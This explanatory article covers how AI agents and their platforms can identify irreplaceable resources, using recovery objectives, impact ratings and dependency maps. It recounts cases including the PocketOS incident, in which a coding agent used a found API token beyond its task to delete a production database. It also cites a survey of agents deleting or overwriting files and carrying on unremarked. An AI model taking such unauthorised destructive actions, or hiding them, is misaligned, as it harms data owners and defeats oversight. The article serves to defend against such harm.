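# Teaching autonomous agents which resources are irreplaceable before they act on them

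## What makes a resource irreplaceable, and how agents have destroyed data

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A developer may ask one to repair a failing program, tidy a disk or move a website to a new server, and then leave it to work. The model acts through tool calls, each a request to run one command or use one service, such as reading a file, querying a database or deleting a disk. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request. One session can run to hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents damage files. The harness is part of the agent's platform, which is all the software and services through which the agent acts,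 from a coding tool on a laptop to the cloud provider that holds a company's data.

A resource is anything an agent can change or destroy, such as a file, database, backup, cryptographic key, account or machine. Most resources an agent handles, like temporary files and test data, can be lost without harm. Occasionally, though, a resource is the only copy of something a person or business needs, and the command that destroys it may look just like one that deletes temporary files. To avoid such losses, the agent or its platform has to tell the two apart before the command runs. Engineers who plan for disasters have long-standing methods for part of this task, and AI alignment researchers have proposed others.

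### Criticality, irreplaceability and reversibility

People tend to conflate three properties when they talk about "important data". A resource's *criticality* is how much harm follows, and how fast, when people lose it or cannot reach it. A resource is *irreplaceable* if nobody could restore or rebuild it, at acceptable cost, from what would remain after its loss. *Reversibility* is a property of actions, not resources. An action is reversible if a named party can undo its effects with the authority and records that party already has.

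The web server that takes a shop's orders is critical, because sales stop the minute it fails, but it is easy to replace if the shop's engineers keep a script that builds a new one. Losing the only copy of a folder of family photographs stops no work, and perhaps nobody notices for a year, but nobody can take the pictures again. An agent that ranked resources by how soon somebody would complain about losing them would put the photographs near the bottom.

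Moving that folder to the recycle bin is a reversible action on an irreplaceable resource, at least until the bin empties. Permanently deleting a folder of downloaded installers is irreversible because no command brings the files back, but the owner can download them again in ten minutes. Some irreversible actions destroy nothing. If an agent publishes a password, the owner still has it and can change it at once, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, nobody can unread a leaked credential.

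Under these definitions, whether a resource is irreplaceable depends on what would remain after it is destroyed, so a backup that would be lost in the same event doesn't help. Engineers use the term "failure domain" for a set of resources that one event can destroy together. Whether an action is reversible depends on who is trying to undo it. A cloud provider's customer may be unable to undo a deletion that the provider's engineers can undo in half an hour, as a small software company found in April 2026.

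### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X on Saturday 25 April, while the company was still missing its recent data. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It stored its data with the cloud provider Railway on a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk.

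The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. By Crane's account, it decided on its own initiative to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it has permission to act. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also be used to delete any volume in the account.

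The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds, without a confirmation step. The volume held PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on.

To Crane, the backups appeared to be lost too. He wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself and had mentioned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. The newest backup he could reach was three months old. Restoring it brought the service back, but without the last three months of data. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were missing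 from the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it gave a reply that the press soon called a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had neither checked whether other environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that they tend to please the user. The reply is therefore poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, but it does identify two checks the agent could have made beforehand, either of which might have prevented the deletion. The reply also quotes the rule the agent had broken, which forbade destructive *git* commands (git is a tool developers use to track versions of code) unless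 the user asked for them. Taken literally, that rule did not cover cloud volumes. It restricted one kind of command, but this deletion was dangerous because of the data on the volume.

Published accounts differ on the date of the deletion. Crane wrote on Saturday, 25 April, that it had happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science also gives 24 April. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, both count from 25 April, apparently because Crane's post appeared that day. Farrant also reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post the 30 hours are the time between the deletion and his writing. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, though the recent bookings stayed missing beyond those 30 hours.

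### What Railway restored, and who could have known

The data was restored that Sunday, according to Leib, who quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it back within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Cooper confirmed that timing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane also reports the recovery.

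The accounts are less exact about how much data was recovered. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware describes the data as recovered "apparently in full", while Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports only that Railway recovered the more recent data. Crane confirmed the recovery in the posts that reporters quoted and did not mention anything missing. Railway therefore most likely restored everything, but of these accounts, only its own says so without qualification.

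Abdelwahab also explained why the backups had seemed to be gone. The agent had used an old API route that passed the deletion on to the backup records, so the dashboard showed the backups as unavailable. Besides the backups that customers schedule, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" of their data at another site, in case a machine or a whole data centre fails. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway restored from. Crane had read his screen and the documentation correctly but still reached the wrong conclusion, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him otherwise.

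In the terms defined above, the database was highly critical. Its deletion was irreversible for PocketOS but reversible for Railway, so the database was not irreplaceable. Restoring it on Sunday did not help the people at the rental counters on Saturday or recover the lost working day.

A customer who deletes a cloud volume may not get the data back, even though PocketOS did. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported making the same API call on the wrong volume and losing a company's production data. The customer asked for any internal snapshot Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, quoted the documentation to that effect, and explained that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The thread ends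 without a recovery and does not establish whether Railway held a disaster backup of that volume. PocketOS got its data back after a post that drew millions of views and a conversation with the chief executive.

A provider's hidden copies also protect against only some kinds of loss. In May, docrocket-mad, a Railway customer who had read about PocketOS, asked the company for the same rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. This time the volume was intact, but a command inside the running database had dropped the schema, the structure that holds all the tables. The answer on the forum was that Railway's safeguards cover infrastructure events, such as the deletion of a volume, but not valid database commands. An agent with a database password can drop a schema as easily as an agent with an API token can delete a volume. The University of Cambridge's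 guidebook for software teams similarly separates recovery from everyday mistakes, which users can often manage themselves, from recovery after the loss of a platform or data store, with separate recovery targets for each. Sometimes the provider causes the loss, as when Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's systems and the fund's own third-party backup saved the data (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024).

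Railway afterwards changed its API so that volume deletions wait 48 hours before becoming final, as dashboard deletions already did, according to its 1 May changelog, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab added that Railway now also delays deleting the backups and would make it clearer what each token can access. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, but Abdelwahab wrote that tokens limited to one workspace or one project already existed. Both accept that the page where customers create tokens did little to guide Crane towards one of these.

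The new protection has gaps. According to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*, another forum thread from May, deleting a volume starts the 48-hour recovery window, but wiping it does not. Railway warns on its *Backups* reference page that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for one common type of database, the company tells customers that only copies they have exported and stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project, so a customer following that guidance would not rely on Railway to recover lost data.

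On 24 April, customers could not undo a `volumeDelete` call on Railway. By 1 May, they had two days to undo the same call. A model that had learned Railway's behaviour from documentation written in March would have been out of date by then. An agent has to look up whether an action is reversible, because the answer depends on the service, the time and the route used.

### How agents damage files, in 207 cases

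PocketOS is a single case, well known partly because its founder writes vividly. Zhong and colleagues looked more broadly, collecting 290 public reports of agents misusing a computer's files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were problem reports on the software site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which somebody had demonstrated a working attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Their figures on harm are based on the 207 incidents and exploits.

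Overwriting was the most common form of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced real source code with placeholders or emptied files. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets 17%. A safeguard that checked only for deletions would miss the largest group. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, the user's other files or stored secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

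In many of the individual cases, as with PocketOS, the agent destroyed something while trying to fix something else. One agent, trying to supply a missing header file (a small piece of code needed to build a program), removed all the build tools. Another had permission to delete the files it had created and deleted all of the project's code. A third tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde is shorthand for that directory. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the users whose awareness is known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, but the call had already run.

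Zhong and colleagues traced causes across all 290 reports and found the model at fault in 168 and the harness in 218, with many counted under both. In 52 of the harness cases, a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop a short Python program that deletes the same file.

These percentages describe reports, so they can't be read as the odds of losing data in a given session. Millions of people use coding agents, and the study didn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a spoiled draft, which probably inflates the share of severe cases, and losses that nobody has noticed yet are missing entirely. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They studied files on the user's own machine,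 so the deletion of a cloud volume would fall outside their scope. The survey does establish that destruction by agents is a recurring problem across 13 products, and that a large share of the reported losses was permanent. Similar reports have appeared since the survey closed, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

### An invented example: the rental firm

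Accounts of real incidents seldom list everything the agent could have reached, so this example uses an invented firm. The firm rents out cars from a handful of branches and keeps its data with a cloud provider. An agent with access to the firm's storage has to reduce the monthly bill, and it can see eight resources.

| Resource | What it is | Other copies or sources |
|---|---|---|
| Live bookings database | Reservations, customers and payments, changing all day | The nightly backup, up to 2 a.m. |
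| Nightly backup | An encrypted copy of the bookings database for each of the last 30 nights | The live database, for current data only |
| Staging copy | A copy of the bookings database for testing, which developers refresh on the first of each month | The live database |
| Cache | Recent answers to "which cars are free?", which keep the website fast | Refills itself from the live database |
| Sales report | Monthly totals that a script computes from the bookings | The script and the bookings |
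| Scanned contracts | Images of signed rental contracts | None: the firm shreds the paper after scanning, and the nightly backup leaves the scans out |
| Encryption key | The one key that opens the nightly backups | None |
| Unlabelled folder | 40 gigabytes, last changed 14 months ago, with no owner on record | Nobody knows |

The agent sees names, sizes, dates and perhaps how often programs open each item, rather than this table, and these are poor guides to what is irreplaceable. The website reads the cache thousands of times a day, yet the firm could restore it within an hour. Hardly anyone opens the scanned contracts, and they take up a lot of space, so an agent told to save money might well target them. But the firm needs them when a customer disputes a damage charge, and it has no substitute for them.

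The value of several entries depends on circumstances. If the live database fails at five in the afternoon, the backup restores everything up to two that morning, and the firm loses fifteen hours of bookings unless somebody can rebuild them from emails and card payments, as Crane had to. The staging copy is disposable on most days, but if the database and its backups are both gone, it becomes the best record the firm has, at most a month old. Deleting the encryption key would make thirty nights of backups unreadable without interrupting any rentals. The firm would need to notice, create a new key and take a fresh backup before the live database next failed.

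An unlabelled folder may contain leftover files from an abandoned test, or the only photographs of a crash that is still before the courts. An agent cannot tell which from the folder's size and date.

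## Rating resources by the cost of losing them

An agent has to rely on somebody who knows the business to learn what an unlabelled folder is worth. Many organisations have already made such judgements so that they know what to restore first after a fire, a flood or a failed disk. They use business impact analysis, which rates an organisation's activities and resources by how much harm their loss would do over time. An agent can use these ratings as a guide to criticality, although nobody designed them to show what is irreplaceable.

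The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, last revised in 2010, sets out the procedure in three steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for government agencies, but private firms can also use it. The international counterpart, ISO 22301, is for organisations that need to keep delivering products and services during a disruption. The current edition dates from 2019, with a 2024 amendment on climate action, and comments on a draft revision closed in May 2026. A companion document, ISO/TS 22317:2021, gives guidelines for the impact analysis.

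### How the analysis works

Planners first list the activities a system supports, then work out with the managers who run them how the harm grows as an outage lengthens. In NIST's example, an office can go 72 hours without processing invoices, a stoppage that would affect more than 1,000 staff. It can go only 30 hours without preparing a report, because the press would start to raise concerns. Each limit is the activity's *maximum tolerable downtime*, the longest outage the responsible manager is willing to accept.

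The planners then list what each activity needs, including people, buildings, equipment, software, data files and vital records. Finally, they rank those resources for recovery. Each resource gets a *recovery time objective* (RTO), the longest time the organisation plans to go without it.

The RTO normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because people need time to clear the backlog once the system is back. Suppose the car rental firm can cope without its bookings database for eight hours. During an outage, branch staff write bookings on paper, at 40 an hour. After six hours they have 240 to type in, which takes four clerks two hours at two minutes per booking. The RTO for the database is therefore six hours.

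The *recovery point objective* (RPO) is how much recent data, measured in time, the organisation accepts losing. NIST treats it separately from the maximum tolerable downtime, and the two can differ widely. A firm may be running again in ten minutes but have lost a day's data, or be down for a fortnight and lose almost none.

Shorter recovery time objectives cost more to meet, since a mirrored system that takes over at once is far more expensive than a tape backup. NIST suggests plotting the cost of disruption and the cost of recovery against the length of the outage, and setting the objective where the curves cross. That may not be the point of lowest total cost, which is where one more hour of downtime would cost as much as it saves in recovery spending. The chart is still useful for getting managers to estimate the cost of downtime.

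Organisations commonly sort the results into a few levels, or tiers. US agencies use the three in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199: low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one and high for a severe or catastrophic one. They rate each type of information separately for loss of confidentiality (unauthorised disclosure), integrity (unauthorised change or destruction) and availability (interrupted access). A system gets the highest rating of anything it holds. If the rental firm kept its cache and its scanned contracts on one volume, the volume would get the higher of their ratings. That rating would help an agent decide whether to delete the volume, but not which of its files to delete.

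In the NIST report *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) advise analysts to assume that a loss happens at the worst time, such as an online shop's busiest day of the year. They also consider consistent ratings more important than exact ones, because managers mostly use the ratings to compare resources. In NIST's *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (2018), analysts check the ratings by working down from the organisation's goals to its systems and their components, then back up, tracing how each component's failure would affect everything above it.

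### What the rental firm stands to lose

The rental firm takes 40 bookings an hour around the clock, and reconstructing a lost one from emails and card payments costs about 60 dollars in staff time. The cost of losing the live database, leaving aside the downtime, is then:

bookings per hour × hours since the last usable copy × cost per booking

With a nightly backup, the worst moment for a failure is just before two in the morning, when the last copy is almost 24 hours old. The firm could lose up to 960 bookings, which would cost 57,600 dollars to reconstruct. If it met a one-hour RPO, it would lose at most 40 bookings, which would cost 2,400 dollars to reconstruct.

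A failure at a random moment would cost half as much on average, so hourly copies would save about 27,600 dollars per failure. At an extra 6,000 dollars a year, they would pay for themselves if the firm expected to lose the database more often than about once every four and a half years. A firm worried only about failing disks might reasonably decline them. It should redo the calculation before giving an agent permission to delete volumes, because the agent adds another way to lose the database.

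The RPO is only a target, and a firm can have a one-hour RPO while its backup job has been failing for a week. Its real exposure is the time since the last backup it knows it can restore. Suppose the firm last tested a backup nine days ago and restored it successfully. It can be sure only of recovering data up to that day. The nine days since then hold 8,640 bookings, which would cost 518,400 dollars to reconstruct. The later backups are probably sound, but an agent that deletes the live database is relying on backups that the firm hasn't tested.

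### A record an agent can read

Quinn and colleagues recommend that organisations keep the results of the analysis in a register, alongside a central list of assets that names each one's business owner, system owner, operators, and security and privacy contacts. Part of their purpose is to help incident responders, who need to find out quickly what an event has hit and whom to call. An agent needs much of the same information before it acts, in a form that a program can read. For three of the rental firm's resources, the record might look like this:

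| Field | Live bookings database | Cache | Scanned contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of reservations | Head of reservations | Legal manager |
| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| RTO | 6 hours | 12 hours | 5 days |
| RPO | 24 hours | None needed: it refills itself | None set |
| Last tested restore | 9 days ago | Yesterday | Never: no backup exists |
| Who may approve deletion | Head of reservations and chief engineer together | Any engineer on duty | Legal manager |

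An agent that read only the tiers would delete the contracts before the cache. The last two rows would prevent this because they show that the contracts have no backup and that the agent must ask the legal manager. The record should also include the date of its last review, because owners leave and backup arrangements change.

Cloud platforms can already store parts of this record. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers attach tags or labels to many resources. These are short name-value pairs, such as `owner: legal` or `tier: 3`, which an agent can look up before it acts. But the platform will delete a volume tagged `critical` like any other unless the customer has also written an access rule that checks the tag.

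A deletion lock does block the action. On Microsoft's Azure, a resource with a "CanNotDelete" lock cannot be deleted until someone with sufficient rights removes the lock. Amazon's managed database service has a similar setting called deletion protection. Like Railway's safeguards, these locks do not cover commands run inside the database. An agent with an administrator's credentials could also remove the lock. And the lock doesn't show why it was set, so an agent blocked by one cannot tell whether it protects the company's accounts or a forgotten experiment.

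Some security products rate assets automatically. Microsoft's Security Exposure Management has built-in rules that mark certain machines, accounts and cloud resources as critical, such as the domain controllers that check logins on a Windows network, and customers can add their own. This works well for standard equipment, which a rule can recognise by its role, but the aim is to show defenders which assets an attacker would most want to reach. The built-in rules would probably miss a folder of scans that nobody has opened for months, because it has no recognisable role.

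### The Atlassian deletion of April 2022

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira and the shared wiki Confluence, already had recovery objectives, tested backups and peer review for its scripts. On 5 April 2022, one of those scripts deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, cutting off 775 customers. No AI agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake.

Atlassian (2022) explained in its review of the incident that its engineers had meant to delete an old app called Insight, whose functions were now built into one of the company's main products. The team requesting the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app on those sites. The API accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to, without warning whether it was an app or a site. A site contains all of a customer's Atlassian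 products, with their users and permissions. The script was also run in the wrong mode, according to a company statement quoted by TechRadar (2022). It ran in the mode that deletes items permanently, which compliance rules sometimes require, instead of the mode that marks them for deletion and leaves them recoverable.

Atlassian's usual checks missed the error. Reviewers had checked which part of the API the script called, and how, but not the identifiers. A test in staging could not have caught the error because those identifiers did not exist there. The first production run, on 30 sites, succeeded because its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding. The company's monitoring did not raise an alarm because the sites were deleted through a standard workflow, and the company first learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket eight minutes after the script started. A small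 trial is a sensible precaution for an agent too, but it shows little about the full run if the full list of targets comes from a different source.

At the time, Atlassian promised to restore top-tier services such as Jira and Confluence in under six hours after a disaster, according to IT Pro's *Atlassian needs two weeks to fix cloud outage* (2022). The first customers got their sites back after three days and the last after almost two weeks, roughly 50 times as long as promised. Atlassian met its one-hour RPO for most customers, restoring their databases to a point five minutes before the deletion. For 57 customers, some databases came back in an older state. Atlassian later recovered the missing data and was still helping those customers restore it when it published the review.

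The recovery took so long because Atlassian had no automated way to restore several hundred customers to a live environment that others were still using. Each database held many customers' data, so engineers had to extract the deleted customers' records from the backups piece by piece. Atlassian had prepared for the loss of a database, a service or a group of data centres, for corrupted data, and for the deletion of a single site. It could also have restored all its customers to a new environment.

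Their first method created a new site for each deleted one, so they had to replace the old identifiers with new ones throughout the customer's data. Each batch took about 70 steps and 48 hours, and restoring every site this way would have taken three weeks. A second method reused the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site. The script had also deleted customer contact details along with the sites. Many customers could not file a support ticket, because the form required the address of a site that no longer existed.

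An RTO therefore applies only to the kinds of event its planners had in mind. Even if Atlassian could restore one site in six hours, it could not necessarily restore 883 in that time, because they all needed the same engineers and tools. Records like the rental firm's have the same weakness, because each describes the loss of one resource. An agent running a command over hundreds of resources could find an acceptable RTO on every record and still cause an outage of weeks. Before such a command runs, the agent or its platform has to count the resources it will affect and check whether anyone has ever restored that many at once.

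Published recovery objectives can also exclude the customer's own mistakes. Atlassian now states an RPO of one hour and an RTO of six hours for its cloud products, but says it does not use its backups to reverse destructive changes customers make, such as deleting projects or sites. A customer whose agent deleted a Jira project could not count on either figure.

After the incident, Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions and reduced the number of services that could delete anything. By November 2022, it was working on a 14-day delay before any site deletion became final, during which administrators could ask for the site back. It also planned quarterly recovery exercises, starting with a simulated deletion on the scale of the April incident.

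### Why a low tier does not mean replaceable

The rental firm's analysts have good reason to put the scanned contracts in the lowest tier, because customers seldom dispute a damage charge, and when they do, the firm can wait five days for the contract. But the five-day RTO assumes that the scans will come back, and they won't if an agent deletes them. The analysis estimates the cost of an interruption, so the agent still needs an estimate of the cost of permanent loss.

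FIPS 199 classes the destruction of information as a loss of integrity and the interruption of access to it as a loss of availability. In one of its examples, the contract information of an office that makes large purchases is rated moderate for integrity but low for availability. Under NIST's contingency guide, though, planners choose a backup and recovery strategy according to the availability rating. The plans for recovering that information would therefore follow from the lower rating, even though the higher one covers its destruction.

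A low rating can even help make a resource irreplaceable. NIST does not require a second storage site for systems with a low availability rating, and its example strategy for them is a simple tape backup. This saves money on the systems that matter least for continuity, but it leaves their data with fewer copies in fewer places, so a single event is more likely to destroy them all. An agent should therefore not treat a low rating as permission to delete, though it can treat a high one as a reason for caution.

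Quinn and colleagues address part of this problem. They point out that impact analysis has historically dealt with availability, which is still the main focus of ISO/TS 22317. They propose also rating *sensitivity*, meaning the harm from a loss of integrity or confidentiality, and note that an asset's value may go far beyond its replacement cost. A firm that followed this advice would probably rate its contracts higher. But the harms they list are to the organisation's own mission, finances and reputation. If a scanned contract is a customer's only proof that a scratch was there before the rental, losing it harms the customer, and the firm might not count that harm. FIPS 199 is broader because its ratings include harm to individuals.

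Adding more kinds of harm to the analysis does not help with items that no current activity uses. The analysis starts from a list of activities and covers only the resources they use, so it misses the crash photographs that may be in the unlabelled folder, at least until a court asks for them. An agent should read a missing entry in the register as "unknown" rather than "low".

The encryption key is easy to underrate for a different reason. Deleting it would interrupt no rentals, so an estimate based on downtime would put the harm at zero. A footnote in FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect system information, such as password files and key-management data, at the level of the most critical or sensitive user data the system handles. By that rule, the key gets the same rating as the bookings database, but the firm can apply the rule only if somebody has recorded which backups the key opens.

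## Finding out what depends on a resource

A dependency map is a graph showing which services, data and people rely on which resources. Each arrow runs from a thing to something it cannot work without, such as from the nightly backup to the encryption key that opens it. Before deleting a resource, an agent has to follow the arrows backwards to find everything that needs it. Engineers can declare these dependencies in writing, observe them while the system runs, or infer them from code and documents, but each method misses some.

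### Declared dependencies

Many organisations keep a configuration management database, a list of their systems and connections that staff maintain by hand or with scanning tools. Others use infrastructure code, text files describing the servers, disks and networks that a tool such as Terraform then creates. If the file for a web server names a database, an agent can read that dependency directly.

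Infrastructure code leaves out anything somebody created by hand in a cloud provider's dashboard. It also describes what equipment exists better than who or what uses it. The rental firm's files would show the storage that holds the scanned contracts, but not the legal manager who opens them. Lists kept by hand go out of date. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) considers them workable only for small or unchanging systems. Large applications can consist of thousands of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network.

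### Observed dependencies

Software can record which programs communicate with each other. In distributed tracing, developers add code that tags each request and logs every service it passes through. Tracing misses services without that code, such as old or bought-in software. Monitoring network traffic requires no changes to the software, but machines on a private network often share one public address, so the traffic doesn't show which one is communicating. Landau and colleagues' tool identifies the machine by adding an identifier to a single packet of each connection. They tested it on three applications, each with 16 to 34 dependencies, under three network arrangements. In most of the nine combinations, it found every dependency and reported no false ones.

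Even a perfect recorder captures only what happens while it is running. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) mapped the same demonstration shop several times and found between 22 and 30 connections, depending on the run. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that found 32 connections among 20 services in three minutes, but the researchers had built the test system themselves and sent every service a steady stream of requests. They state that they have no evidence about code that runs rarely.

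Rare jobs are easy to miss. Suppose a script sends the rental firm's insurer a batch of scanned contracts every 90 days, and an agent checks 30 days of access logs that start at a random point in that cycle. The chance of missing the job is:

1 − (days watched ÷ days between runs) = 1 − 30/90 = 2/3

If a quarterly job uses the contracts, an agent that watches for 30 days has a two-in-three chance of missing it. For a yearly job, the chance is 92%. Watching for 90 consecutive days would catch the quarterly job for certain, but watching for three separate 30-day periods chosen at random would still miss it 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ is about 0.30.

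Some dependencies have no schedule. Nobody reads the rental firm's encryption key unless they are restoring a backup. A month of logs would show one read, from the restore test nine days ago, but a week of logs would show none.

Logs can also lose records. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had failed during a nearby incident. With ordinary logs, the agents wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases, sometimes because they took missing records for silent failures. With a log reader that first checked whether the records were complete, they made no such mistakes. An agent planning a deletion could take missing records of use as proof that nobody uses the resource.

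### Inferred dependencies

A program that reads source code can find the insurer's script even if the script has not run for months, as long as the program searches the place where the code is stored. It will miss a spreadsheet on an employee's laptop, and it may miss names that a script assembles while running. These programs are also often specialised. Code2DFD, which *Network Centrality as a New Perspective on Microservice Architecture* (2025) describes as one of the most effective and widely applicable, reads only Java projects built with one particular framework.

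Language models can look for dependencies in almost any code or document. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports a manual check in which a model correctly identified everything a function relied on for 93.22% of functions. Conventional code-reading tools score between 77.4% and 99.2%. But the model was looking for what each function calls, which is usually visible in the function itself. An agent about to delete a function needs to know what calls it, which requires searching the whole codebase. The agent could have the model list the calls made by every function and then search those lists for the function it plans to delete, but at that accuracy about one list in fifteen would contain at least one error.

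Models do worse with written descriptions than with code. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) reports on a model that had to work out from a system's written requirements which services communicate. Without worked examples in its instructions, the model found 84% of the real connections, but more than half of the connections it listed were false. With examples, it found 95%, and 28% of the connections it listed were false.

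*An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on documents from nine infrastructure projects. The models were much better at identifying components than at identifying the dependencies between them, and they seldom proposed the same dependencies. A majority vote would therefore have discarded correct dependencies that only one model had found. The framework instead keeps each proposal with the passage that supports it, for a human analyst to accept or reject. The researchers also point out that when several models agree about one paragraph, they are all interpreting the same piece of evidence.

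An agent deciding whether to delete something should combine the declared, observed and inferred dependency maps, and treat a dependency in any of them as real until somebody disproves it. The firm can lose data if the agent misses a dependency, whereas a false one usually just leads the agent to ask a human an unnecessary question.

### Passing criticality along the arrows

With a map, an agent can work out ratings for resources that nobody thought to rate highly. The principle is that a resource inherits the highest rating among the things that cannot work without it, reduced where a tested substitute exists:

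1. Give every resource and activity the tier its owner assigned, and mark the rest "unknown".
2. For each arrow, take the tier of the thing that needs the resource. If the resource has a substitute that somebody has tested and that would survive its loss, lower this tier by one level.
3. If the result is higher than the resource's current tier, raise the resource to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

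The procedure always finishes, even if two services depend on each other, because tiers can only rise and there are only three of them. In the rental firm, where tier 1 is the most critical, it gives these results:

| Resource | Owner's tier | What cannot work without it | Tested substitute | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 3 | Recovery of the bookings database (tier 1) | None | 1 |
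| Encryption key | 3 | Nightly backup | None | 1 |
| Cache | 2 | Nothing: the website only slows down | Not needed | 2 |
| Scanned contracts | 3 | Disputes over damage charges (tier 3) | None | 3 |
| Unlabelled folder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No running program uses the key, but it ends up in tier 1 because recovery depends on the backup and the backup depends on the key. This works only if the firm has put recovery on the map as a separate activity. The bookings database runs without a backup, so a map of everyday operations would have no arrow to the backup, and both the backup and the key would stay in tier 3. The staging copy does not count as a substitute for the backup, because it can be a month old and the firm accepts losing at most 24 hours of bookings.

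If the firm stored a second key in a safe and opened a backup with it, the first key would drop to tier 2. It should not drop further, because losing it would leave the firm with only one. The agent also has to recalculate the tiers after every deletion. Both keys would start in tier 2, but once one is gone the other belongs in tier 1, and an agent working through an old list could delete both.

Other systems measure an action's "blast radius", or how far its damage could spread. For each service within a set number of steps on the map, the method in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) multiplies the service's share of traffic by the estimated probability that the action will slow it down or cause errors, then adds up the results. This score suits an agent that restarts busy services, but it would be zero for deleting the key, because that would slow nothing down.

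*BTAE* (2026), which describes a system for AI software engineering, instead counts everything a change could reach. In the system's own code, one core file reaches 268 other items and a peripheral file only 14. The system requires human review for the changes with the greatest reach. Counting works well for code edits, but it too would underrate the key, which has only one arrow leading to it.

Inheriting the highest rating has the drawback of putting widely shared resources, such as the login service and the network, in tier 1. An agent that had to ask permission for every change to them would be tiresome to work with, though few tasks require deleting them. The procedure also passes on only criticality, so the scanned contracts stay in tier 3 even though nobody could replace them.

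### How Meta removes unused code and data

Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) explains how the company decides that something is safe to delete and introduces its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF). It uses the example of Moments, a photo-sharing app that Meta launched in 2015 and shut down in 2019. Moments shared infrastructure with Facebook, so engineers couldn't simply delete everything it used.

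SCARF checks whether a type of data, such as a database table, is in use before deleting it automatically. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that SCARF searches an index of Meta's code for anything that appears to query the data, and counts reads by live services. It ignores reads by backup software, which would copy a table whether or not anyone needed it. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes an additional plain text search, which is a precaution because programs sometimes refer to a table by a name that the index does not recognise as a reference. Any sign of use blocks automatic deletion, so even an old debugging script that nobody runs will protect the data it mentions until somebody removes the script or an engineer overrides the block.

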